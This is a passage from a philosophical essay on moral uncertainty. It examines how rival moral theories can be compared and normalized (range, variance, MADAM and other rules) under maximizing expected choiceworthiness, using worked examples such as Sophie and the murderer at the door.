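Shared content can also help with theories that lack an interval scale. In Tarsney's example, David accepts absolute moral prohibitions, and thinks one applies whenever an act is more than 50% likely to violate it. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten innocent people, but doesn't know whether Thomas is a malicious attacker or an innocent threat, or whether morality forbids killing innocent threats. Tarsney suggests that David may not kill Thomas if it is more than 50% likely that Thomas is innocent and the prohibition covers innocent threats. If David's credences in these two claims were 0.8 and 0.6, and he treated the claims as independent, the probability that both are true would be 0.48, so he could kill Thomas.

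Tarsney calls a group of theories that can be compared in this way a comparability class, and admits that such classes may be few and small. Two theories that share a good may still not belong to the same class. If Clara would believe in hedonism only if moral realism were true, and in pluralism only if it were false, she would have no obvious reason to think a hedon (a unit of pleasure) has the same value on both theories. The method also doesn't extend to an agent who could kill one person to save others and is torn between utilitarianism and an absolutist theory. Nothing in either theory would establish that the number of lives needed to justify the killing is seven rather than six or twelve.

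### Comparisons from the agent

Jacob Ross, another defender of MEC, suggested working backwards. If it seems clear what an agent with certain credences should do in some dilemma, one can infer the intertheoretic comparisons that would support that choice. Tarsney complains that this leaves the comparisons unexplained. Stefan Riedener's constructivism avoids the complaint by denying that there is any independent fact to explain. On this account, a comparison between theories is the result of an ideal deliberation about what to do in light of one's uncertainty. Norms for revising beliefs guide the deliberation, including one to change existing moral beliefs as little as possible.

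An agent could in principle use convictions about particular cases to compare any pair of theories, including total utilitarianism and a view on which only benefits to existing people matter. But the agent needs enough of these convictions to fix a scale, and two agents with the same credences could end up with different scales. Equal say would have no special authority under this method. An agent convinced that one theory's concerns were generally more serious than another's could build that into the comparison.

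Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that agents should assign credence directly to hypotheses about how valuable each option is, all of which use a single unit, and none to moral theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that MEC then faces no problem of comparison, but asks how an agent could justify such credences. In his example, someone is unsure whether eating fish is permissible because W. D. Ross's moral theory and Peter Singer's would give different answers. The person then finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing one function, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximizing another. The person can now consider the functions without the theories, but still has no reason to believe that the functions share a unit.

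Another of Aboodi's characters has conflicting intuitions of her own. It seems to her that animal suffering hardly matters compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is mere prejudice. If the intuition is right, she assigns eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1. If it is wrong, she assigns eating −6 and avoiding −1, using the same unit. She gives each possibility equal credence, so eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, and she doesn't eat the fish. Aboodi thinks this comparison can be justified because she built both hypotheses herself and used one unit throughout. It would be just as justified if she called the hypotheses theories. The method is much less promising when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts or peers, which is also when people most often have whole rival theories to weigh.

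Makins relies more on the agent's psychology. He proposes replacing an option's choiceworthiness on a theory with how much the agent would desire that option, supposing the theory were true. MEC then becomes maximizing expected desirability. All the numbers measure the strength of one person's desires, so there are no separate units to convert. The proposal also works for the Ten Commandments, since someone can imagine that they are binding and ask how much they would want to obey.

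Makins says this avoids routine fanaticism because instrumental rationality does not require anyone to care about morality to any particular degree. For example, if the agent in the lying case believed the near-absolutist view, she might want to avoid a lie about as much as she wants to save 100 lives. At a credence of 0.0001% in that view, avoiding the lie matters to her only as much as a ten-thousandth of a life, so she would readily lie to save someone. But she gets this result by caring far less about lying than the theory implies she should, and Makins accepts that she may be open to moral criticism. Someone who wants to care exactly as much as morality requires still faces the old problem, because she has to decide how strongly to desire each option on each supposition, and nothing in the proposal, including equal say, settles that.

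### Combining comparable theories first

Content-based comparison and normalization need not compete. Tarsney notes that MacAskill, in a 2014 thesis, recommended variance normalization only where no other basis for comparison exists. Together with Tarsney's classes, this suggests a mixed procedure:

1. Sort the theories into classes whose members share a unit.
2. Within each class, average the theories' values, weighting each theory by its share of the class's credence.
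3. Normalize the averaged values of each class.
4. Apply MEC to the classes, giving each one the total credence of its members.

The sorting works only if comparability is transitive, so that no theory belongs to two classes. Tarsney finds this plausible and assumes it without argument. He also leaves open that different classes share no scale, in which case the agent would average within each class and then follow the most credible one.

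Some judgments favour normalizing over guessing. Suppose an agent with equal credence in Kantianism and utilitarianism could push one innocent person in front of a trolley, which would save another innocent person and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. On utilitarianism, the two lives cancel out, so only the damage to the car matters. As Tarsney observes, killing the person seems more wrong on Kantianism than saving the car is good on utilitarianism. If that is right, theories that share very little can be compared to some extent, although the intuition is much too coarse to fix an exchange rate.

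### Splitting and overlapping theories

Equal say applies to a list of theories, which the agent may be able to draw up in more than one way. Dividing a theory into exact copies makes no difference if the copies share its credence, because each has the same normalized values and their contributions add up to the original theory's. My Favourite Theory, which follows the theory with the highest credence, lacks this stability, because a theory with credence 0.55 can lose its lead when it is divided in two. Gustafsson and Torpman counted theories as distinct unless the agent was certain that they would never recommend different acts. MacAskill objected that the favourite could then be a theory with minuscule credence. Tarsney pointed out that choosing a favourite class of theories instead of a single favourite reduces this problem.

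Variants that conflict are harder to handle. Suppose an agent can keep or break a promise, and will then give to a charity for people or one for animals. Two consequentialist theories have credence 0.275 each. Both imply that breaking the promise would do good, but they rank the charities differently. On a third theory, with credence 0.45, only the promise matters.

| Option | Consequentialist, favours people (0.275) | Consequentialist, favours animals (0.275) | Average of the two | Promise theory (0.45) |
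|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break, give to people | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Break, give to animals | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Keep, give to people | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Keep, give to animals | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent normalizes the three theories separately by variance, each option that breaks the promise totals 0.275 × 2/1.41 − 0.45, or about −0.06. Each option that keeps it totals about 0.06, so the agent should keep the promise even though the promise theory has a minority of the credence. If the agent averages the consequentialist theories first, breaking the promise totals 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the agent should break it. The consequentialist theories have less influence over the promise when they are normalized separately because part of each theory's fixed variance comes from the charities, which the two theories rank in opposite orders.

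More generally, suppose $n$ theories share a total credence of $p$ equally, and the correlation between the values of any two is $\rho$. After separate variance normalization, the standard deviation of their combined contribution is

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

A single theory with credence $p$ would contribute $p$. If ten theories share that credence equally, together they contribute about 0.32$p$ when uncorrelated, about 0.74$p$ when each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and almost $p$ when they are near-copies. By this measure, splitting a theory into variants can greatly reduce its total influence but can never increase it.

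Averaging first prevents this loss but introduces a different distortion. If the two consequentialist theories differed ten times as much about the charities, the promise would be a minor matter on each theory. Their average would be unchanged, though, so normalizing it would still give the promise question all of the class's influence. The agent could avoid this by giving the class one multiplier that brings the average variance of its members to the common level. In the example, that multiplier is 1/1.41, and the agent again keeps the promise. This seems the safer version of the mixed procedure, since it preserves the comparison within the class and doesn't magnify the small agreement that remains after the members' disagreements cancel. But it also restores the penalty for disagreement, so the influence of a school of thought still depends on how much its members have in common.

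## How the rules treat two-level, outlier and lopsided theories

The principle of equal say is too vague to single out one of the six rules, but it might be clear enough to eliminate some. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues test the rules on theories that spread their values over the options in very different ways, looking for cases where a rule plainly favours one theory over another, and they reject max-mean, mean-min and range normalization as a result. Their argument is strong against max-mean and mean-min but weaker against range normalization, where part of it also counts against variance normalization.

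### Four shapes of theory

A top-heavy theory places most options near the top of its scale and a few far below. One example is a consequentialist theory on which things can't get much better than they usually are but can get enormously worse. A bottom-heavy theory places most options near the bottom and a few far above.

A bipolar theory puts almost every option at one of two levels. An example is a view that forbids violating rights and permits everything else, with little difference in value among the acts in each group. On an outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad. A utilitarianism with very distant upper and lower bounds might be an example, because few possible acts would take the world anywhere near either bound.

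Here is a small example of each. The bipolar and outlier theories are the two from the earlier six-option decision, with the first theory's values multiplied by 10.

| Shape | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-heavy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Bottom-heavy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Bipolar | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlier | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

All four theories have a range of 10 before normalization. The next table gives the distance between each theory's best and worst options after normalization. For example, the top-heavy theory has a mean of 8, so max-mean divides its values by 2 and leaves a distance of 5.

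| Rule | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy | Bipolar | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 5 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean-min | 1.25 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2 | 3.40 |
| MD | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2 | 3.21 |
| MADAM | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

### A theory and its inversion

The bottom-heavy theory in the table inverts the top-heavy one by giving each option 10 minus its top-heavy value. Whenever one theory ranks one option above another, the other theory ranks them the opposite way, with the same difference in value. An agent with equal credence in both should presumably be indifferent among all six options.

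Max-mean divides the top-heavy theory's values by 2 and the bottom-heavy theory's by 8, so a point on the top-heavy theory counts four times as much. The agent therefore follows the top-heavy theory in every choice among these options if her credence in it exceeds 0.2. Under mean-min, she follows it only if her credence exceeds 0.8.

This happens with any lopsided theory. If $w = -v$, the maximum of $w$ is minus the minimum of $v$, and the mean of $w$ is minus the mean of $v$, so

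$$\max w - \mu_w = \mu_v - \min v$$

Inverting a theory swaps the statistics that max-mean and mean-min use. These rules therefore treat a theory and its inversion alike only when the mean lies halfway between the extremes. The other four statistics depend only on distances between values, which inversion doesn't change.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason to treat rare disasters differently from rare triumphs. The closest thing to a reason is Stuart Armstrong's argument for max-mean. If the mean is what a random policy would achieve, a follower of the top-heavy theory gains only 2 by taking control, while a follower of the bottom-heavy theory gains 8, and max-mean equalizes those gains. But whenever one of these theories gains from a choice, the other loses the same amount, so a rule that lets the top-heavy theory win every time at a credence of 0.21 does not seem to give them an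 equal say.

### Sophie and the murderer at the door

Range normalization passes the inversion test, so the case against it relies on bipolar and outlier theories. In one example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying.

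If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian theory has a range of 20 billion lives. Range normalization makes lying as bad on the absolutist theory as falling the whole way from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. Suppose the family has four members, and let $p$ be Sophie's credence in the absolutist theory. She may not lie if

$$p > (1-p) \times \frac{4}{20{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

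which is true whenever $p$ is above about 2 in 10 billion. At her actual credence of 1%, she could lie only to save more than about 202 million people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that she still may not save her family if her credence is just 0.000001%, and they find this incredible.

MacAskill and colleagues present the case as an objection to Lockhart's principle, but it doesn't apply to the principle as Lockhart stated it, which covers only the acts available in the situation. Sophie's only acts are lying and not lying, so each theory would have a range of 1 and she would lie, by 0.99 to 0.01. The startling result follows only if the range covers every option anyone could conceive of.

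Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a version of each rule that averages the statistic over the sets of options the agent might face, weighting each set by its prior probability. Suppose that half of these sets include a lie, and that one in a million has all 20 billion lives at stake while the rest have very little at stake. The utilitarian theory's average range is then about 20,000 lives, and the absolutist theory's is half the badness of a lie. The rule forbids Sophie to lie if her credence in absolutism is above about 1 in 10,000. A credence of 1% is still enough to forbid the lie, but the threshold is 500,000 times higher than before.

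### What variance normalization changes

If a two-level theory forbids a share $q$ of the options, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ times the gap between the levels. A theory that forbids half the options has a gap of 2 standard deviations, the smallest possible. Variance normalization therefore shrinks a bipolar theory's range relative to an outlier theory's.

How much this helps Sophie depends on how the utilitarian theory's values are spread over the options that count. The table assumes that the absolutist theory forbids half of those options. In the last three rows, half of the options at the bounds have the best outcome and half have the worst, and all the others are close to the midpoint.

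| Spread of utilitarian values | Standard deviation, in lives | Sophie may not save four if her credence in absolutism exceeds | At 1% credence, a lie must save more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between the bounds | 5.8 billion | 3.5 in 10 billion | 117 million |
| 1 option in a million at a bound | 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 202,000 |
| 1 in a trillion at a bound | 10,000 | 0.02% | 202 |
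| 1 in 10,000 trillion at a bound | 100 | 2% | 2 |

Variance normalization lets Sophie save her family only if the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is under about 198 lives. Even one option in a trillion at the theory's bounds is far too many to keep it that low. Such options might well be even rarer among the choices people face, but the case as described doesn't settle this.

The absolutist theory's own spread matters too. If it forbids only one option in a hundred, a lie is about 10 standard deviations worse than a permitted option, instead of 2. If it forbids one in a million, a lie is 1,000 standard deviations worse. So a prohibition carries more weight the less often it applies. Someone who wants theories to have equal influence over a whole series of decisions may welcome this, but it makes Sophie's problem worse.

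MADAM and MD don't square the distances, so rare extremes affect them much less than they affect variance. Suppose one option in a trillion is at a bound, and the options are on average about one life from the median. Under MADAM, lying loses 2 units and saving four people gains nearly 4, so Sophie may lie unless her credence in absolutism is above about 66%. Under MD the threshold is between 50% and 66%, and under variance it is 0.02%. On these assumptions, the case that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use against range normalization also favours MADAM and MD over variance.

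The advantage reverses when prohibitions are rare. If the absolutist theory forbids one option in a hundred, a lie is 100 units worse than a permitted option under MADAM, about 50 under MD and 10 under variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find no clear intuition for choosing among these three rules. They observe that, relative to outlier theories, MADAM gives bipolar theories little weight and MD gives lopsided theories slightly more weight than variance does.

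### How much the cases prove

MacAskill and colleagues describe their examples as suggestive but not conclusive, since other rules might do equally well and variance might do worse on other cases. That is fair, but the inversion argument is stronger than this implies. It applies to every lopsided theory and assumes only that turning a theory upside down shouldn't change how much influence it has, so it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to a particular example.

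The Sophie case relies on readers' reactions, which may have more than one source. Most people think it is obviously right to lie to a murderer, and they may be reporting that view instead of judging what someone with Sophie's credences should do. A better test would keep the same credences and the four lives at stake but use a prohibition that more readers take seriously, such as an absolute ban on torture. If 1% credence in that ban seemed a reasonable ground for refraining, reactions to the original case would be evidence about people's views on lying more than about normalization.

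Readers may also dislike letting a 1% credence decide anything, but that would be an objection to MEC, not to the range. The narrower objection that equal ranges do not give theories equal influence over ordinary decisions still seems right. A theory that puts every forbidden act at the bottom of its scale uses its whole range whenever the prohibition comes up, while an outlier theory almost never uses more than a small fraction of its range.

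### Why range normalization still has defenders

Daniel Hausman claims that the zero-one rule is the only possible one. He takes literally the idea that utility measures only how far a person's preferences are satisfied, and he doesn't appeal to fairness. If two people both get their worst outcomes, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can have more utility than the other. Someone who thinks one person's worst outcome is lower than another's must be using some further notion of wellbeing. The same reasoning equates their best outcomes, and their choices among gambles fix the utilities in between. If utility is unbounded, there is no best or worst outcome to equate, so comparison is impossible.

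In Weintraub's account of Hausman's argument, the next premise is that the zero-one rule is unfair, and the conclusion is that wellbeing can't be preference satisfaction. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, likewise notes that Hausman doesn't think preference satisfaction is the morally relevant notion of utility.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*, reconstructs the argument in terms of evidence. If people's choices are the only information allowed, nothing could show that John at his best outcome is better off than someone else at theirs, so the two must be equally well off. Sevilla rejects the rule because it would imply this even if John were depressed and the other person happy. The inference also has a gap, since a lack of evidence for a difference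 is compatible with the two not being comparable at all.

The argument is weaker still for moral theories. Choiceworthiness measures the strength of reasons, not how fully someone has met a theory's demands. Even if two theories each have a worst option, the reasons against those options need not be equally strong.

Range normalization is also simple, because it needs only a theory's best and worst values and no measure over options, whereas Sophie's verdict under variance changes enormously with the measure. But range normalization can't give any positive weight to a utilitarianism with no upper bound, because that theory's range is infinite. Its variance may still be finite if very large values are rare enough. Karni and Weymark defend their zero-one scale partly on the grounds that it makes a gamble's utility easy to calculate, as the average of its outcomes' utilities, but the calculation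 is just as easy after dividing by the standard deviation.

### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism has the longest formal history of any rule here. Karni and Weymark list six earlier axiomatizations, published between 1998 and 2021. One, by Amrita Dhillon in 1998, contains errors, and Börgers and Choo say in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017) that they don't know whether Dhillon's main result can be repaired. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that economists have criticized zero-one utilities almost as often as they have used them.

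Arrow's axioms include the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken it mainly by letting strength of preference matter. The drawback is that an option nobody would choose can affect the result. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing this in 1951.

In the earlier six-option decision, f beats c under range normalization if credence in theory 2 exceeds 0.667. Adding an option worth 0 on theory 1 and −90 on theory 2, which is worse than c on both theories, raises this threshold to 0.952. Under variance normalization, the same addition raises the threshold from 0.541 to 0.931. *Quantifying Inefficiency* develops a related measure that normalizes only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no one can be made better off without making someone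 else worse off. Applied to theories instead of people, this would leave only c and f, and f would win at any credence in theory 2 above 0.5, with or without the extra option.

Börgers and Choo keep a much weaker part of Arrow's condition. They imagine a social planner who can shift probability between each person's best and worst outcomes, and they ask at what rate the planner would trade such a shift for one person against a shift for another. Under relative utilitarianism the rate is always one for one. They reach this result in stages:

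1. The planner respects unanimous preferences, and the rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. Social value is then a weighted sum of zero-one utilities, in which each person's weight depends only on their own preferences.
2. Suppose everyone regards some option as equivalent to the same gamble over the other options. Changing which gamble that is must not change the rate. This "invariance" axiom forces each person's weight to be constant, whatever their preferences.
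3. The planner treats everyone symmetrically, so all the weights are equal.

The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it excludes some combinations of preferences.

Variance normalization satisfies every condition here except invariance. It amounts to weighting each person's zero-one utility by the inverse of its standard deviation. Each weight depends only on that person's preferences, and the rule treats everyone alike. But an option that everyone regards as equivalent to a gamble still counts towards the standard deviation, so changing the gamble can change the weights. Neither changing the gamble nor duplicating an option can change the range, so neither affects range normalization.

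Börgers and Choo present their axioms as a description of a planner's choices and don't argue that anyone ought to accept them. Anyone who uses the result to defend range normalization therefore has to argue for invariance. One possible argument is that the extra option adds no information about what a theory values, because its value follows from the values of the others. This is persuasive if the measure over options only reflects how someone happened to list them, but much less persuasive if it reflects how often the options come up, because a theory's influence on an agent's life depends on that frequency.

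## The distance argument for variance normalization

Cases like Sophie's don't rule out variance, MADAM or MD normalization. To choose among them, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues try to define exactly how much "say" a theory has, meaning how far it can influence a choice at a fixed credence. Their first definition starts from uniform theories, which give every option the same value and so have no say in which option MEC picks. Multiplying any theory's values by smaller and smaller factors, such as 0.1 and then 0.01, brings it arbitrarily close to a uniform theory and shrinks its influence toward zero. This suggests measuring a theory's say by its distance from the nearest uniform theory.

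Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe this as a budget. Every theory starts out uniform, with the same amount of credit, and spends it on moving its values apart. Suppose for the moment that theories share a unit, and take a theory that gives option A the value $x$ and everything else 0. A second theory could double its say by giving A the value $2x$. They suggest it could also gain more say by keeping A at $x$ and giving some other option a nonzero value.

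By ordinary distance, the second theory is further from uniform than the first only if there are at least four options. With two options, it gives both the value $x$, so it is uniform and does not affect the choice. With three, it gives $x$ to two of them and is exactly as far from uniform as the first theory, because it rates one option below the others where the first rates one above. The relevant distance is to the nearest uniform theory, which need not be the all-zero theory it started from.

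### Theories as points

With two options, A and B, each theory is a point on a graph, with the value of A on the horizontal axis and the value of B on the vertical axis. The uniform theories form the diagonal line where the two values are equal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give three example theories: $T_1 = (-4, 1)$, $T_2 = (3, 4)$ and $T_3 = (4, 1)$.

The shortest route from $T_1$ to the diagonal meets it at a right angle, at the point where both coordinates equal $T_1$'s mean of −1.5. Each of $T_1$'s values is 2.5 from that mean, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance is $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2}$, or about 3.54. Dividing both deviations by 3.54 while keeping the mean fixed brings $T_1$ to a distance of 1, with each value now about 0.71 from the mean. The table shows the same calculation for the other two theories.

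| Theory | Nearest uniform theory | Distance | Rescaled to distance 1 | z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1 = (-4, 1)$ | (−1.5, −1.5) | 3.54 | (−2.21, −0.79) | (−1, 1) |
| $T_2 = (3, 4)$ | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.71 | (2.79, 4.21) | (−1, 1) |
| $T_3 = (4, 1)$ | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.12 | (3.21, 1.79) | (1, −1) |

Suppose an agent has equal credence in $T_2$ and $T_3$. With the original numbers, A has the higher expected choiceworthiness, 3.5 to 2.5, but only because $T_3$'s values are further apart. After rescaling, both options have an expected choiceworthiness of 3, so the agent is indifferent.

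The last column gives the theories' z-scores. These lead to the same choices as the rescaled values, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sum up their proposal as comparing theories by their z-scores. $T_1$ and $T_2$ have the same z-scores because, with only two options, every theory that prefers B does. All six rules agree when there are two options, so the example gives no reason to prefer variance to its rivals.

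### Three distances and three rules

With $n$ options, a theory is a point $(v_1, \dots, v_n)$ in $n$-dimensional space, and the uniform theories form the line of points $(a, \dots, a)$. The metric, or definition of distance, determines which normalization rule equalizes theories' distances from that line.

**Euclidean distance gives variance normalization.** This is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If $\mu$ is the theory's mean, then

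$$\sum_i (v_i - a)^2 = \sum_i (v_i - \mu)^2 + n(\mu - a)^2$$

because the deviations from the mean sum to zero and the cross term disappears. Only the last term depends on $a$, and it is smallest when $a = \mu$. The nearest uniform theory is therefore the mean, and the distance is $\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - \mu)^2}$. For a fixed number of options, this is proportional to the standard deviation.

**The sum of absolute differences gives MADAM normalization.** The distance to $(a, \dots, a)$ is now $\sum_i |v_i - a|$. Raising $a$ slightly brings it closer to every value above it and further from every value below it, so the total falls if more values lie above $a$ than below. The total is therefore smallest at the median, where the counts on each side balance. The distance is then $n$ times the average distance from the median.

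**The largest absolute difference gives range normalization.** The distance from $v$ to a constant $a$ is now the larger of $\max v - a$ and $a - \min v$. It is smallest, at half the range, when $a$ is halfway between the extremes, because moving $a$ in either direction increases one of the two differences.

Here are the three distances for the earlier six-option decision, in which theory 1 has the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and theory 2 has 0, 4, 5, 5, 6, 10. The ratios are the exchange rates the rules gave before.

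| Metric | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Ratio | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 3 | 12 | 4 | MADAM |
| Euclidean | 1.22 | 7.21 | 5.89 | Variance |
| Largest absolute difference | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | Range |

These metrics belong to an infinite family, defined by raising the absolute differences to a power $p \geq 1$, adding them and taking the $p$th root. The sum of absolute differences has $p = 1$, Euclidean distance has $p = 2$, and the largest difference is the limit as $p$ grows. For this pair of theories, the ratio rises steadily with $p$. An agent with credence 0.55 in theory 2 picks option f when $p$ is 2 and option c when $p$ is 2.2, so a small change in the metric can reverse a decision.

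Max-mean and mean-min normalization don't correspond to any metric. Turning a theory upside down leaves its distance from the uniform line unchanged, but it can change the gap between the theory's maximum and mean, and the gap between its mean and minimum. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the exclusion of these two rules as a result of the argument.

The distance idea excludes less than their discussion suggests. They connect it with variance, MADAM and range, but MD normalization fits too. Define the size of a theory as its mean absolute difference between pairs of options plus the absolute value of its mean, and let the distance between two theories be the size of their difference. This meets all the usual requirements for a distance and treats every option alike. Uniform theories have no differences between options, so the distance from a theory to $(a, \dots, a)$ is its mean absolute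 difference plus $|\mu - a|$. The nearest uniform theory has $a = \mu$, which leaves only the mean absolute difference. This metric is contrived, but it shows that "equal distance from the uniform theory" is compatible with all four of the rules that pass the inversion test, so the choice between them depends entirely on the metric.

### The square root of the number of options

In their main text, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the Euclidean distance equals the standard deviation. This is true on the definition in their appendix, where the standard deviation is the square root of the *sum* of squared deviations. MacAskill and colleagues define variance in the usual way, as the *average* squared deviation, but repeat the claim that the two are equal. With the usual definition,

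$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{n} \times \text{standard deviation}$$

In the two-option example, $T_1$ has a standard deviation of 2.5 and a distance of 3.54, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation. A theory at a distance of 1 therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.71, not 1.

This is harmless for any one decision, because $\sqrt{n}$ is the same for every theory and MEC ignores a factor that all theories share. It matters if the agent sets the scale by averaging over decisions of different sizes, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face a choice between keeping and breaking a promise or a choice among 200 charities. One theory has a standard deviation of 1 in the promise decision and is indifferent among the charities. Another has a standard deviation of 1 among the charities and is indifferent about the promise. Their average standard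 deviations are both 0.5, but their average distances are 0.71 and 7.07. If the agent equalizes the average distance, the charity theory's values shrink ten times as much. In a rare case where keeping the promise conflicts with supporting a better charity, one standard deviation on the promise theory then counts for as much as ten on the charity theory.

Taken literally, the budget metaphor supports this result, because a theory with views about 200 options has moved further from uniformity than one with views about two. But the result also means that a theory loses influence whenever someone lists its options more finely, so the usual standard deviation is the better choice. It can still be treated as a distance if we multiply each squared difference by its option's weight in the measure over options. The nearest uniform theory then assigns every option the weighted mean, and the distance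 to it is exactly the weighted standard deviation. MacAskill and colleagues introduce similar weights so that dividing an option in two doesn't change a theory's variance.

### Why Euclidean distance?

MacAskill and colleagues use Euclidean distance without considering alternatives, and conclude that variance normalization is the only rule that gives theories equal say in this sense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are more careful, saying that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct" and that this argument alone doesn't establish variance normalization. They think it narrows the options to rules based on a natural notion of distance, of which variance, MADAM and range are the most distinctive. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract of *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which claims two proofs that variance normalization has desirable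 properties all other methods lack. The distance proof establishes such a property only if Euclidean distance is the right kind.

They favour Euclidean distance because it is the only distance in the family of powers that treats all directions in the space alike, so rotating a theory around the origin never changes its length. They accept that someone with different mathematical tastes might choose another metric.

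One theory might give four options the values (1, 1, −1, −1), and another might give them (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). A rotation turns one theory into the other, so both are at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the nearest uniform theory. Under the sum of absolute differences, the distances are 4 and 2.83. Under the largest difference, they are 1 and 1.41. Treating all directions alike, as Euclidean distance does, therefore gives a theory that divides the options into two equal groups exactly as much influence as one that is indifferent between two options and places the other two 1.41 times as far from zero.

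Neutrality between options doesn't require this. It requires only that swapping the options' labels make no difference, and no swap turns one of these theories into the other. All three metrics are neutral. Treating every rotation alike is a much stronger demand, and it is hard to see why fairness between moral theories would require it.

There is a more practical point in favour of Euclidean distance. Once each theory has a mean of zero, the cosine of the angle between two theories is the correlation between their values. If two theories have credences $p$ and $q$, the same variance (set to 1) and correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their combined contribution to expected choiceworthiness is

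$$\sqrt{p^2 + q^2 + 2pq\rho}$$

Under variance normalization, the combined say of two theories depends only on their credences and correlation. Under MADAM or range normalization, two pairs of theories can match in both and still have different combined say. This makes variance much easier to work with, and it is why the earlier formula for splitting a theory into variants was so simple. But this convenience doesn't show that the other rules are unfair.

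### The geometry of utility space

A theorem from voting theory might seem to offer independent support. Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, wanted a neutral way to generate random voters whose preferences cover gambles as well as candidates. Since each voter's unit and zero point are arbitrary, they treat all the utility functions that represent the same preferences as a single point. They then ask how to measure the distance between two such points, and impose two conditions:

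1. Relabelling the candidates doesn't change any distance.
2. Shortest paths preserve agreement. Suppose Betty gradually wins Alice over to her own preferences, and Alice's views take the shortest route. If both women preferred one gamble to another at the start, Alice should go on preferring it all the way.

The theorem covers only Riemannian metrics, which measure a path by adding up tiny steps whose lengths obey Pythagoras's theorem. With four or more candidates, exactly one such metric satisfies both conditions, apart from an overall scale. It represents each voter by utilities that sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1. These points form a sphere, and the distance between two voters is the angle between them. Multiplying these utilities by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the variance-normalized ones. With three candidates the theorem fails, because range normalization, which sets each voter's lowest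 utility to 0 and highest to 1, yields another metric that satisfies both conditions.

The theorem closely resembles the argument for variance normalization, but it concerns how far apart two sets of preferences are after their units have been removed, and a theory's say depends on the size of its unit. Durand and colleagues have to exclude the voter who is indifferent between all the candidates, because no distance on their space can include that point. The argument about say needs that point, since one measures everything from it. A defender of range normalization could accept the whole theorem, use angles to describe how similar two theories are, and still set each theory's unit by its range.

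Durand and colleagues themselves say that the theorem "conveys no message for interpersonal comparison of utilities". In their example, one voter has utilities (0.00, 0.71, −0.71) and another has utilities (0.57, 0.22, −0.79). Moving from candidate 1 to candidate 2 is a gain of 0.71 for the first voter and a loss of 0.35 for the second, and they deny that anyone can compare the two. Variance normalization makes this comparison. If the voters were two equally credible moral theories, MEC would rank option 2 above option 1 because the gain of 0.71 is larger than the loss of 0.35.

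One step of their proof does carry over. An inner product is a rule that defines lengths and angles. On theories with a mean of zero, every inner product that treats the options symmetrically is a multiple of the usual one. So if a theory's say is a length that comes from an inner product, neutrality between options is enough to give variance normalization. This argument is simpler than the one from treating all directions alike, but it still assumes the inner product, and MADAM and range normalization use lengths that don't come from one. The condition about Alice and Betty doesn't help, because every inner product satisfies it. Considering only Riemannian metrics already assumes something close to Euclidean distance.

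Another worry, which applies to every metric, is that distance counts options that have no chance of winning. Adding a hopeless seventh option, worth −90 on theory 2, to the six-option decision raised that theory's Euclidean distance from 7.21 to about 88. By the distance measure, theory 2 had gained influence, so variance normalization shrank its values to compensate. But the new option gave theory 2 no more influence over the choice between c and f, so shrinking its values left it with less influence than before. Equal distance is a good guide to equal influence only when all options are about equally likely to be in contention.

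## The voting-power argument for variance normalization

A theory influences a decision only by changing which option comes first. Distance from a uniform theory measures this influence poorly when some options have no chance of winning. The second argument in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* is based on a direct measure of this influence, adapted from voting power, which is the chance that a vote is decisive.

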